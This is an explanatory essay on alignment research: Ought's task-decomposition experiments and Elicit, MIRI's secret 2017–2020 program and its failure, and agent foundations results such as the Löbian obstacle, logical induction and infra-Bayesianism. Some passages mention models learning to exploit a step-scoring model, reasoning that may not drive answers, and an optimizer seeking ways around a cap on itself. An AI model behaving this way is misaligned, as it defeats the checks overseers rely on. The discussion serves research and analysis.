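Ought's main published test of the approach with language models was *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). It started with the method Elicit then used, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and a GPT-3 model answered from it. A developer compared the results with correct answers, used a new tool called ICE to find the step that had gone wrong, improved that step and tried again.

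They worked on two tasks involving randomized medical trials. The first was to say whether a trial used a placebo and describe it. The second was to list a paper's experiments and their treatment groups (arms), and report how well participants kept to the treatment. They then tried the methods from the second task on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers. The figures below are for papers or questions they had held back for testing.

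| Task | Test items | Elicit's existing method | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the arms of each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions from QASPER | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, although correct placebo descriptions rose only from 5 to 13 out of 20. It is less clear that imitating careful human reasoning produced the gains. To determine whether a trial used a placebo, the researchers had copied their own way of reading one, identifying each arm and asking whether it looked like a placebo. They had also added a cruder method that asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers, and almost all the improvement came from this method. A simple search for words such as "placebo"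 and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, but only 10% on descriptions.

On the other tasks, the best method selected paragraphs better and gave the model examples of good answers. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Although the developers could inspect the steps, they had the correct answers throughout and chose steps by whether they raised the score, so the study did not test supervision where nobody knows the right answer.

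Process supervision was ahead at the time because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. But in the paper, Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision" on performance unless the tools for process supervision became much better.

### Elicit becomes a company

In September 2023 Ought spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By then Elicit had more than 200,000 users a month, up from about 1,500 in early 2022. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members with no financial interest in the new company, approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property. They had legal advice and an independent valuation.

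Ought kept a stake in Elicit but had almost no staff left. Its board said Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

A year earlier, Ought's staff had written that balancing research against users' needs would probably be harder as a for-profit. In 2024 the founders told Latent Space that the change had been uneventful, because they had already been releasing new features every week. They also argued that a research tool has to help people find the truth to make money. That gives the company a reason to make Elicit accurate, but customers may be satisfied with accurate answers even if the system that produces them wouldn't suit a much more powerful AI.

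In 2026 Elicit is an established research product. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* gives a figure of over 5 million researchers and advertises a research agent that gathers evidence and writes reports with sentence-level citations. Annamalai (2026) explained in *Introducing Routines* that users can also have the agent repeat a task daily or weekly.

Tests of Elicit have had mixed results. Prasad (2026), writing for the company in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, reported that Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers in its first 50 results on a biomedical benchmark, compared with 40.3% for the next best system tested. In the comparisons collected by the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a higher share of Elicit's results was relevant than in the searches for completed reviews, but Elicit missed more of the relevant studies. It also made enough mistakes in extracting data that people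 still need to check its work.

### What happened to the research question

Later work by others was more encouraging about one of factored cognition's problems, the buildup of small errors. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would make about a thousand mistakes. The researchers gave each move to separate model calls, provided each call with only the information it needed, and chose the move by vote. They completed the puzzle without an error. But they had supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on problems that nobody yet knows how to split up.

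The evidence on supervision has gone against Ought's hopes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, but not good intermediate steps. The model's score on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek had also tried using a second model to score each step, but found that steps were hard to define and hard to judge automatically, and that a model in training would learn to exploit the scorer. Ought had wanted to avoid this kind of exploitation by supervising the process instead of rewarding outcomes.

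Models trained this way write out their reasoning, but this may not give the transparency Ought wanted. Reppert and colleagues had already pointed out that when a model writes its reasoning and then its answer, nobody can be sure the answer depended on the reasoning. In their approach, one model call could write the reasoning and another could answer from that text alone, so the answer had to depend on it.

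Stronger models could read a whole paper at once, so Elicit no longer had to pick out a paragraph first. Its founders said in 2024 that their focus was moving from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of answers, as it had in the human experiments. Reading whole papers made answers harder to check in one respect, because Elicit now had to look for the supporting passage after the model had answered, and the model might have relied on something else.

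Ought bet that systems built from checkable steps could stay competitive with systems trained on results. Developers now have a strong reason to train on results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the final answer. Ought was always more concerned with questions that have no such check, and success in mathematics is little evidence that training on results will be safe or even effective for those questions. Byun and Stuhlmüller were still arguing for process supervision in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. But a company that builds checkable steps around models trained on results can inspect only what passes between the steps. The reasoning inside each model is as hard to check as before, and more of the work happens inside the models as they take on larger parts of a task.

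## MIRI's undisclosed research, 2017 to 2020

The reasoning inside a trained model is hard to check. Ought tried to work around this problem, but MIRI's 2017 program was a search for another way to build AI, so that developers could understand a system's reasoning from the start. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders know the program only from strategy posts, hiring notices and a few remarks by staff.

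MIRI first mentioned the work in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Its senior staff had come to think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might arrive sooner than they had expected. One reason was AlphaGo, which had gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best within months, without any big conceptual advance. MIRI planned to spend the year on "very preliminary and exploratory" research and to keep it private until at least late 2017. It also began looking for software engineers. By the end of the year it wanted to push harder to try out ideas in code, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

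### The three strands

In November 2018, Nate Soares described three strands of the research in a few sentences each. The strands grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had started a precursor to the work about three years earlier.

The first strand was the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Gradient descent is useful because it can improve almost any program whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, even if the developer doesn't know how to solve the task. Soares wanted a method that was as widely applicable, partly for the same reasons, but whose products people could understand and direct. He did not expect it to match machine learning in speed or ease of use.

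Soares gave one example of a question the research might shed light on: whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Suppose a program plans delivery routes. One simple way to measure its optimization is to ask what fraction $p$ of random routes are at least as good as the one it found:

$$\text{optimization in bits} = -\log_2 p$$

If only one random route in 1,024 is as good as the one a planning program finds, the program has done 10 bits of optimization. A developer could cap the program at 10 bits, but the cap would apply only to its choice of route. While planning, the program might also search for a better planning program or a way around the cap, and that search could be dangerous. MIRI did not disclose how it tried to close such loopholes, or whether it measured optimization this way.

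The second strand concerned "parts of cognition that can be very transparent as cognition". Soares presumably meant that a person should be able to see which part of a system is making a prediction or comparing plans, and what the prediction or plan is about. Early AI programs were often readable in this way because programmers wrote their rules by hand, but they worked poorly in situations the rules didn't cover. Soares did not want to return to such programs or entirely give up processing that has no readable symbols.

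A robot that learns a map from camera images and then plans its path with an ordinary search program would fit this description. People could inspect the map and the plan even if they couldn't follow how the robot turned the images into a map. This example is only a guess at what Soares had in mind, since MIRI never named the parts of cognition it was studying.

In the third strand, MIRI experimented with alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment. He did not name these problems either. One candidate from MIRI's theoretical work is the tiling agents problem of how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Researchers might study this by having a small program write its own replacement, then checking whether the replacement keeps the original goal.

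Soares reported that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working mainly on the new research. It is the most concrete result MIRI linked to the program. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) listed the paper on it as forthcoming.

Soares said all this work aimed at "deconfusion", which he defined as learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn to think about clearly from a textbook. Progress of this kind may not produce anything to show, and Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's results then rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. So outsiders would have found the program hard to judge even if MIRI had published everything.

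### Tools and engineers

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language popular with programmers who like to reason about code mathematically. Before a Haskell program runs, a compiler checks that each function takes and returns the type of data the programmer declared. MIRI said in its 2019 fundraiser post (MIRI, 2019) that experience with dependent types, which let programmers declare much more, was useful for the work. For example, a programmer can declare that a function takes a list of any length and returns a sorted list of the same length, and the compiler will reject code that it can't confirm does this.

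Soares told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code type-checked or whether they had a proof. This suggests the research involved small, exactly defined systems rather than large trained models. But a type-checker can only confirm that a program fits its specification. Someone still has to specify what it means for an AI system to be safe, which is the part MIRI said it was confused about.

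In a November 2019 question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris gave a rare description of the daily work. He spent about half his time on technical research, mostly undisclosed, and said it involved thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to them.

MIRI thought good engineers could now speed up its research, which had previously depended on an unusual type of mathematician. In late 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff over two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It found many recruits through four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists.

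The new staff included Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on an automated genomics lab, as MIRI (2018) noted in its summer update. According to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), James Payor joined after three years at a software startup. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a program that played the video game Dota 2.

MIRI did not usually say who was working on the undisclosed projects, so a recruit's background is a poor guide to what the projects involved. The best-known recruit, the Haskell developer Edward Kmett, was designing a language for complex programs with known desirable properties. When MIRI hired him, it stated that his research was independent of the new directions and not part of its core focus (MIRI, 2018). A year later it said only that he was contributing ideas to its engineering projects.

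### The case for secrecy

MIRI's first reason for secrecy was that its results might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates a lower and an upper limit for each answer instead of a single rounded number, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2. This guards against hidden rounding errors but makes nothing faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one, and that it might take years to find out which.

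Soares also argued that researchers think more freely in private. Many of MIRI's staff held back from ideas that might have dangerous uses, because working out the risks of each one took so much effort. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would be kept private, researchers reported wider-ranging discussions. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, and Soares did not compare what they achieved in open and closed settings.

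He also thought early publication would be of little use. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. In his view, most scientists could wait for the condensed version. MIRI could also release its work later, but it could not take back what it had published.

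The first reason is weaker if AGI is close. Soares acknowledged that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how companies built it. He kept the policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. This is in some tension with MIRI's later reason for giving up on the program, that AGI might come before the work could be finished.

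### Objections and replies

Soares acknowledged many of the drawbacks of nondisclosure in advance and expected them to be substantial. He expected that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, that it would get less useful feedback from scientists elsewhere, and that prospective donors would have less information to judge it by. He hoped to offset some of the recruitment problem, but he expected MIRI to face most of the other drawbacks in full.

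The loss of criticism was especially serious for MIRI because its theory was unusual and it still wanted recruits whose research taste was fairly close to its own. Soares thought there was little useful criticism to lose, because most people in the field were puzzled by MIRI's enthusiasm for its published results, and many who read its papers misunderstood why it had done the work. This is a good reason not to spend years trying to persuade the whole field, but a weaker reason to do without critics, since one capable reader may be enough to find a fatal flaw. MIRI could have shown the work to a few trusted outsiders, and Soares left room for sharing results with selected groups, but MIRI's public posts do not mention an outside review.

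Secrecy also kept other researchers from building on the work, and they might repeat it without knowing. Soares recognized that both problems would get worse the longer MIRI waited to disclose it. Students who hoped to enter the field also had less to learn from.

Donors could not tell from outside whether MIRI's secret research was valuable or going nowhere. Its supporters could point to the work it had published before 2018 and to its willingness to report disappointments, which an organization trying to mislead donors would be unlikely to do. But even from honest progress reports, donors could learn only what the researchers believed, and the researchers could be wrong about their own theory.

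Some donors held back. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that the institute had raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, and that several donors had objected to MIRI's nondisclosure policy or felt unable to evaluate the institute without more published research. MIRI listed this as one of eight possible causes of the shortfall, along with lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in US tax law, but did not know how much each had contributed. The 2018 fundraiser had brought in about $947,000, even though MIRI had explained the policy that November.

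Soares predicted in 2018 that nondisclosure would speed up the research considerably. In each of the next two years, the work went more slowly than MIRI had hoped. Nondisclosure may still have helped, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public, but outsiders could observe no sign of the expected benefit.

### From steady progress to failure

In 2018 nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and some hoped it might eventually lead to ways of working on every basic alignment problem. MIRI's review of that year called progress "steady and significant" but much slower than the staff would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

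In December 2019 Soares again reported "a sense of steady progress", explaining in MIRI's fundraiser post that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, the researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before" or "is contained in", which would simplify their frameworks. But Soares had expected exciting results by then, and was disappointed that so much time had gone into clarifying his own thinking. He still expected such results "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

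A feeling of growing clarity is a weak measure of progress, because researchers can get better at thinking within a framework that is wrong. This program had few demonstrations or outside readers to alert them to such an error. Soares may have been right that he was less confused, but a reader of the 2019 report could not have told whether the program would succeed or be abandoned within a year.

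In December 2020, Soares said that MIRI's search for practical foundations for AI that people could align had "largely failed". The project could have cleared up many of the researchers' confusions and still failed to find those foundations. Soares reported that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it, but he did not report that a particular test had gone badly.

During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to rural areas and lived together in small groups. They found that they got feedback faster and ran more experiments on questions that might change their minds. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest change of direction to come out of this arrangement, but did not describe the experiments or their results.

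### The argument from deadlines

Soares lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left before AGI. Let $s$ be the probability that a program's theory is sound, and $t$ the probability that researchers will finish in time if it is. Then

$$P(\text{the program helps}) = s \times t$$

Soares abandoned the program even though he and many of his colleagues still had some hope in its theory. An invented example shows how this could make sense. Suppose a team thinks its theory has a 50% chance of being sound but only a 10% chance of being finished in time. The program then has a 5% chance of helping. If another idea has only a 20% chance of being sound but a 50% chance of being ready in time, it has a 10% chance of helping. The team should switch to that idea despite having more confidence in its original theory.

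The argument is strongest when there is something better to switch to. MIRI had no such plan in 2020 and was pessimistic about most of the proposals it had seen from others. Its leaders were betting that a search would turn up a better idea than the one they had been working on. The argument also depends heavily on when AGI will arrive. MIRI's researchers disagreed about this in 2017, and their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035.

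### Three explanations for the failure

Soares's three possible explanations were poor execution, an inherently difficult domain and a flawed theory. Different evidence would support each one.

If poor execution was to blame, another team should be able to make progress with the same theory, perhaps with better tools or more experienced engineers. MIRI's records would also help test this explanation, since they would show whether the team finished its planned experiments. The software delays in 2018 are only weak evidence of poor execution, because almost all software projects have delays.

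If the domain is simply very hard, capable teams with different theories should keep getting stuck on the same problems. Other researchers could recognize this pattern only if they knew where MIRI got stuck.

A flaw in the theory could show up as a proof that some property it needs is impossible, or as a result the theory had ruled out, from an experiment the team built correctly. Without such evidence, a flawed theory is hard to tell from a sound one that needs more time.

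The explanations can also overlap. Hard problems make mistakes more likely, and a team working in secret may take longer to notice a flaw in its theory. If so, the decision not to seek outside criticism was part of the poor execution.

MIRI does not appear to have published evidence that would settle the matter. The best test was its attempt to rescue the research, but Malo Bourgon (2024) reported no results from it in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The attempt did not restore the program to its former place, as it might have if a few corrections to the team's methods had been enough. This counts a little against the most hopeful version of the first explanation, though a small effort could easily have missed the right corrections.

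In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the MIRI employee Duncan Sabien wrote that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project, with many people working on a speculative idea.

Sabien's description fits the 2017 program, which Bourgon also called a "research push", but the years don't match. Bourgon says the program was MIRI's main focus from 2017 through 2020, and by the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders were looking for something else. Sabien may have misremembered the dates, or he may have meant the program's last phase or one of the new experiments that some staff took up after the change of direction. He was also giving his own opinion and noted that he could not speak for Soares or Yudkowsky. His remark is therefore not reliable evidence about the 2017 program, and even if he meant that program,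 he did not say why it produced so little.

*A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* argues that the lack of a full account discourages people from suggesting unusual ideas, because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and either kept the failure secret or not bothered to write it up. With a description of what MIRI tried, they would know which ideas to avoid and which nobody has tested.

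MIRI might answer that the danger remains, because a theory that failed to make AI safe could still help someone make it more powerful. Soares acted on a similar worry in a later project. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he kept most of his technical ideas from the researchers working under him because the ideas were close to insights that could make AI more capable. He thought the team could do good work without the ideas if its members were good at research, and that its chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

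## What MIRI's agent foundations research produced

MIRI published its main results in agent foundations, so outsiders can check them, unlike those of the 2017 program. The research started from the hypothesis that nobody can reliably align a mind without a theory of how a system reasons and pursues goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. For example, developers may want an AI to keep its goals while it learns and rewrites its own code. To show that it will, they must define what it means for a physical system to have a goal and to keep it.

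### Agents inside the world

Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, he affects it only through the controller, and nothing in it can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material, so she can improve or damage herself.

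Marcus Hutter's AIXI is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. It is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees that assume the true environment is among those considered therefore don't apply when two such agents share a world.

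Demski and Garrabrant split the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about into four overlapping problems. Decision theory covers how the agent can compare actions when its own choice is another fact about the world. Embedded world-models covers how it can represent the world with a model small enough to fit inside the agent. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that won't use its intelligence against the original agent. Subsystem alignment means making sure that no part of the agent ends up pursuing a goal of its own.

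### The Löbian obstacle

One of the program's best-known difficulties arose in its work on robust delegation. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. $T$ is a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The AI is considering whether to build a successor that also acts only when it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. This is a formal version of the tiling agents problem.

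The original system can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The original can confirm step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 looks harmless, since the original relies on $T$ all the time, but $T$ can't prove it in general. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$" and $T \vdash P$ for the fact that it does. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is

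$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Here $P$ is the statement that a particular action is safe. If $T$ could prove step 2 for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If it could prove the same for every statement, it would prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can prove step 2 only for statements it can already prove.

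The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, and construct a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$". The argument has four steps:

1. If $T$ proves $S$, it can also prove that it has done so. Combining this with the content of $S$, it proves $P$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \to \Box P$.
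2. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. It therefore proves $\Box S \to P$.
3. But $\Box S \to P$ is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ has now proved $S$.
4. $T$ can verify that it has proved $S$, which gives it $\Box S$ and therefore $P$.

The original can get around the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. It can add to $T$ the axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts with five such layers can approve a chain of five successors, and the fifth can't approve a sixth in this way. Developers would expect an AI to build successors that reason better than it does.

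Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that the $5 is better, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If $P$ were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. Both halves of $P$ would then be true, the second because an if-then statement counts as true in logic when its first part is false. So the program can prove $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

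The obstacle is a theorem about agents that require formal proof, but few engineers would build such an agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could be confident in its successor without a proof. MIRI's next major result was a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

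### Logical induction

Standard probability theory can describe uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true statement about a distant digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have to be equally sure of both without calculating anything. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need sensible probabilities for statements they haven't yet worked out.

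*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approached this problem by treating beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Prices change from day to day while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Each trader is a computer program that places orders based on the prices, and its running time on day $n$ may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

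Let $X_i$ be a trader's trades on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and let $D_n$ be the sentences proved by day $n$. A "world" $W$ labels every sentence true or false, and $W(\cdot)$ is the value of the trader's holdings if those labels are right. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} X_i\right) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

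has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit it.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share it holds is worth $1, and the trader makes 50 cents a day from then on. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents.

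Suppose the market must price a long series of claims that some distant digit of pi is even, long before anyone can compute the digits. If it prices each claim at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each, collecting 60 cents a share and paying out $1 on about half of them. The trader earns about 10 cents a share, as long as it keeps its bets small enough to survive a bad run. To avoid being exploited this way, the market must settle on a price near 50 cents. When someone computes a digit, the price of that claim goes to $1 or to nothing. By the same reasoning, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Both results assume that no quick method can pick out digits that are more likely than the rest to be even, or to be 7s.

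A logical inductor can also recognize patterns before it has proofs. For example, a slow program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. For large enough $n$, the market by day $n$ gives a probability near 1 that the $n$th output will be one of the three, which may be long before the program finishes. The prices of the three possible outputs also come to add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

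The market can also price sentences about its own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 80 cents". At a lower price the sentence is true and worth $1, so traders should buy it, and at 80 cents or above it is false and worthless, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, which guarantees that the traders' orders balance at some price. The price of such a sentence approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows.

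These results partly overcome the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, however quickly that length grows from day to day. Roughly speaking, it also trusts its future beliefs, in that if it learned it would later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it would give that sentence a probability of at least about 90% now. But this trust does not extend to a successor's actions, and logical induction has no procedure for choosing actions.

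"Logical Induction" includes an algorithm that meets its criterion. Each day the algorithm adds another trader to a growing list, combines the traders' orders into those of a single trader with strict budgets, and finds prices at which that trader can make almost no profit. The list eventually contains every permitted trader, most of them useless, so the algorithm is far too slow to be practical. No computable formula can give the time it will take to become confident of an arbitrary theorem, because such a formula could be used to decide which statements are provable. Users also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question. The guarantees apply only in the long run, so a market could post meaningless prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion.

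### Infra-Bayesianism

While logical induction dealt with reasoners that haven't had time to work things out, infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses are all wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and gives each a probability. If the true description is on the list, there are good guarantees that the agent will learn to act well. But an agent like Emmy is part of a world far more complex than itself, so its list can't include the true description.

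Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out an alternative in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent tries to learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leaves the rest open. A hypothesis is then a set of probability distributions, containing all those with the property. The agent does not assign probabilities within the set. It judges each action by the worst result that any distribution in the set allows, and picks the action whose worst result is best:

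$$\max_{a} \; \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward from } a]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $C$ is the set and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average reward under the distribution $P$.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every pull, for reasons the agent doesn't know. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and always pulls arm 2. A Bayesian agent needs a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the possible situations. If it spreads its belief evenly over both ranges, it expects 0.5 and 0.6 and also pulls arm 2, but a different prior could lead it to pull arm 1.

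If arm 1's range instead runs from 0.3 to 1.0, the even-handed Bayesian expects 0.65 from it and switches to it, while the worst-case agent stays with arm 2. The worst-case agent would stay even if arm 1 had given higher rewards for a thousand pulls, because whatever sets the probabilities might lower arm 1's once the agent came to rely on it. This caution is sensible against an opponent, but otherwise the agent gives up reward needlessly.

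Kosoy and Appel found that sets of distributions were not enough by themselves, because an agent could make a good plan and then lose its reason for following it. In their example, the agent sees a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right. The expected rewards then depend on what the agent plans to say when the coin lands heads:

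| Plan if the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads and the agent discards the possibility of tails, as an ordinary Bayesian would, the two answers look equally good because either could earn 0. Kosoy and Appel solved this by having the agent remember what it had expected to earn from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When the agent adds these amounts back, it gets the figures in the table and keeps to its plan.

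### Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant also studied where an agent ends and its environment begins. In its 2020 review, MIRI described his Cartesian frames as a successor to models that take this boundary for granted. A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's possible choices as rows, the environment's possible states as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. The same situation can be described by several tables. For example, one might count a thermostat as part of the person who sets it, and another might count it as part of the house. Researchers can then study how these descriptions relate to each other.

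Garrabrant's finite factored sets, published in 2021, are a way to infer the order of events from statistics. The method breaks a set of possibilities into independent factors, and one event comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that determine the other. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are yes-or-no facts, and knowing $X$ helps predict $Y$ but not whether the two match, the method places $X$ before $Y$.

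### The objection that the theory does not reach real systems

Many alignment researchers object that none of this connects to the systems companies build. Language models are trained by gradient descent, and they don't search for proofs that their actions are safe, run a market of traders or store sets of probability distributions. Developers can't work out how to train such a model, or how to check its goals, from a theorem about an ideal reasoner.

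The hypothesis behind the program is also open to doubt. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, and developers have trained networks that are good at mathematics without using logical induction. Supporters can answer that the hypothesis was about reliability, not ability. Early steam boilers often exploded and engineers learned from the accidents, but developers may not get a second chance with an AI more capable than they are. This is a stronger reason to want a theory, but it does not show that the theory has to come first or that it has to be MIRI's.

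MIRI's main defence was that its research was meant to remove confusion, which Soares had called "deconfusion", so that people could eventually ask the right engineering questions. It had never meant to supply a training method. In 2020 it wrote that progress often stalls because researchers are "using the wrong lenses". By this standard, logical induction is a success. Researchers had spent decades listing properties that a reasoner with limited time ought to have, and Garrabrant and colleagues derived most of them from one criterion. Their results would help anyone trying to define precisely what good reasoning is under such limits.

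The weakness of this defence is that clearing up confusion about logical uncertainty might do nothing for alignment, because that confusion may not be what prevents developers from building a safe system. Garrabrant and colleagues listed problems that their theory left open, including how to reason about what would happen if a known program did something it doesn't do. Agents face that question whenever they compare their options, and the program with the $5 and the $10 gets it wrong.

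The objection is weaker against subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant shared Soares's worry that searching for good programs, as gradient descent does, can produce a program with its own aims. That worry applies to existing trained networks, but *Embedded Agency* describes the danger without offering a way to detect or prevent it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a practical test of their ideas. Researchers could pick a narrow subject, use a small collection of fast traders and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent. They described the outcome as an untested empirical question. A good result would have been the most direct reply to the critics.

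### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept developing these ideas since MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues returned to the question of when an agent's properties will survive in its successors. They sketched positive results for agents that maximize expected utility instead of demanding proof, which removes the assumption that caused the Löbian obstacle. The agents, which are still idealized, use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

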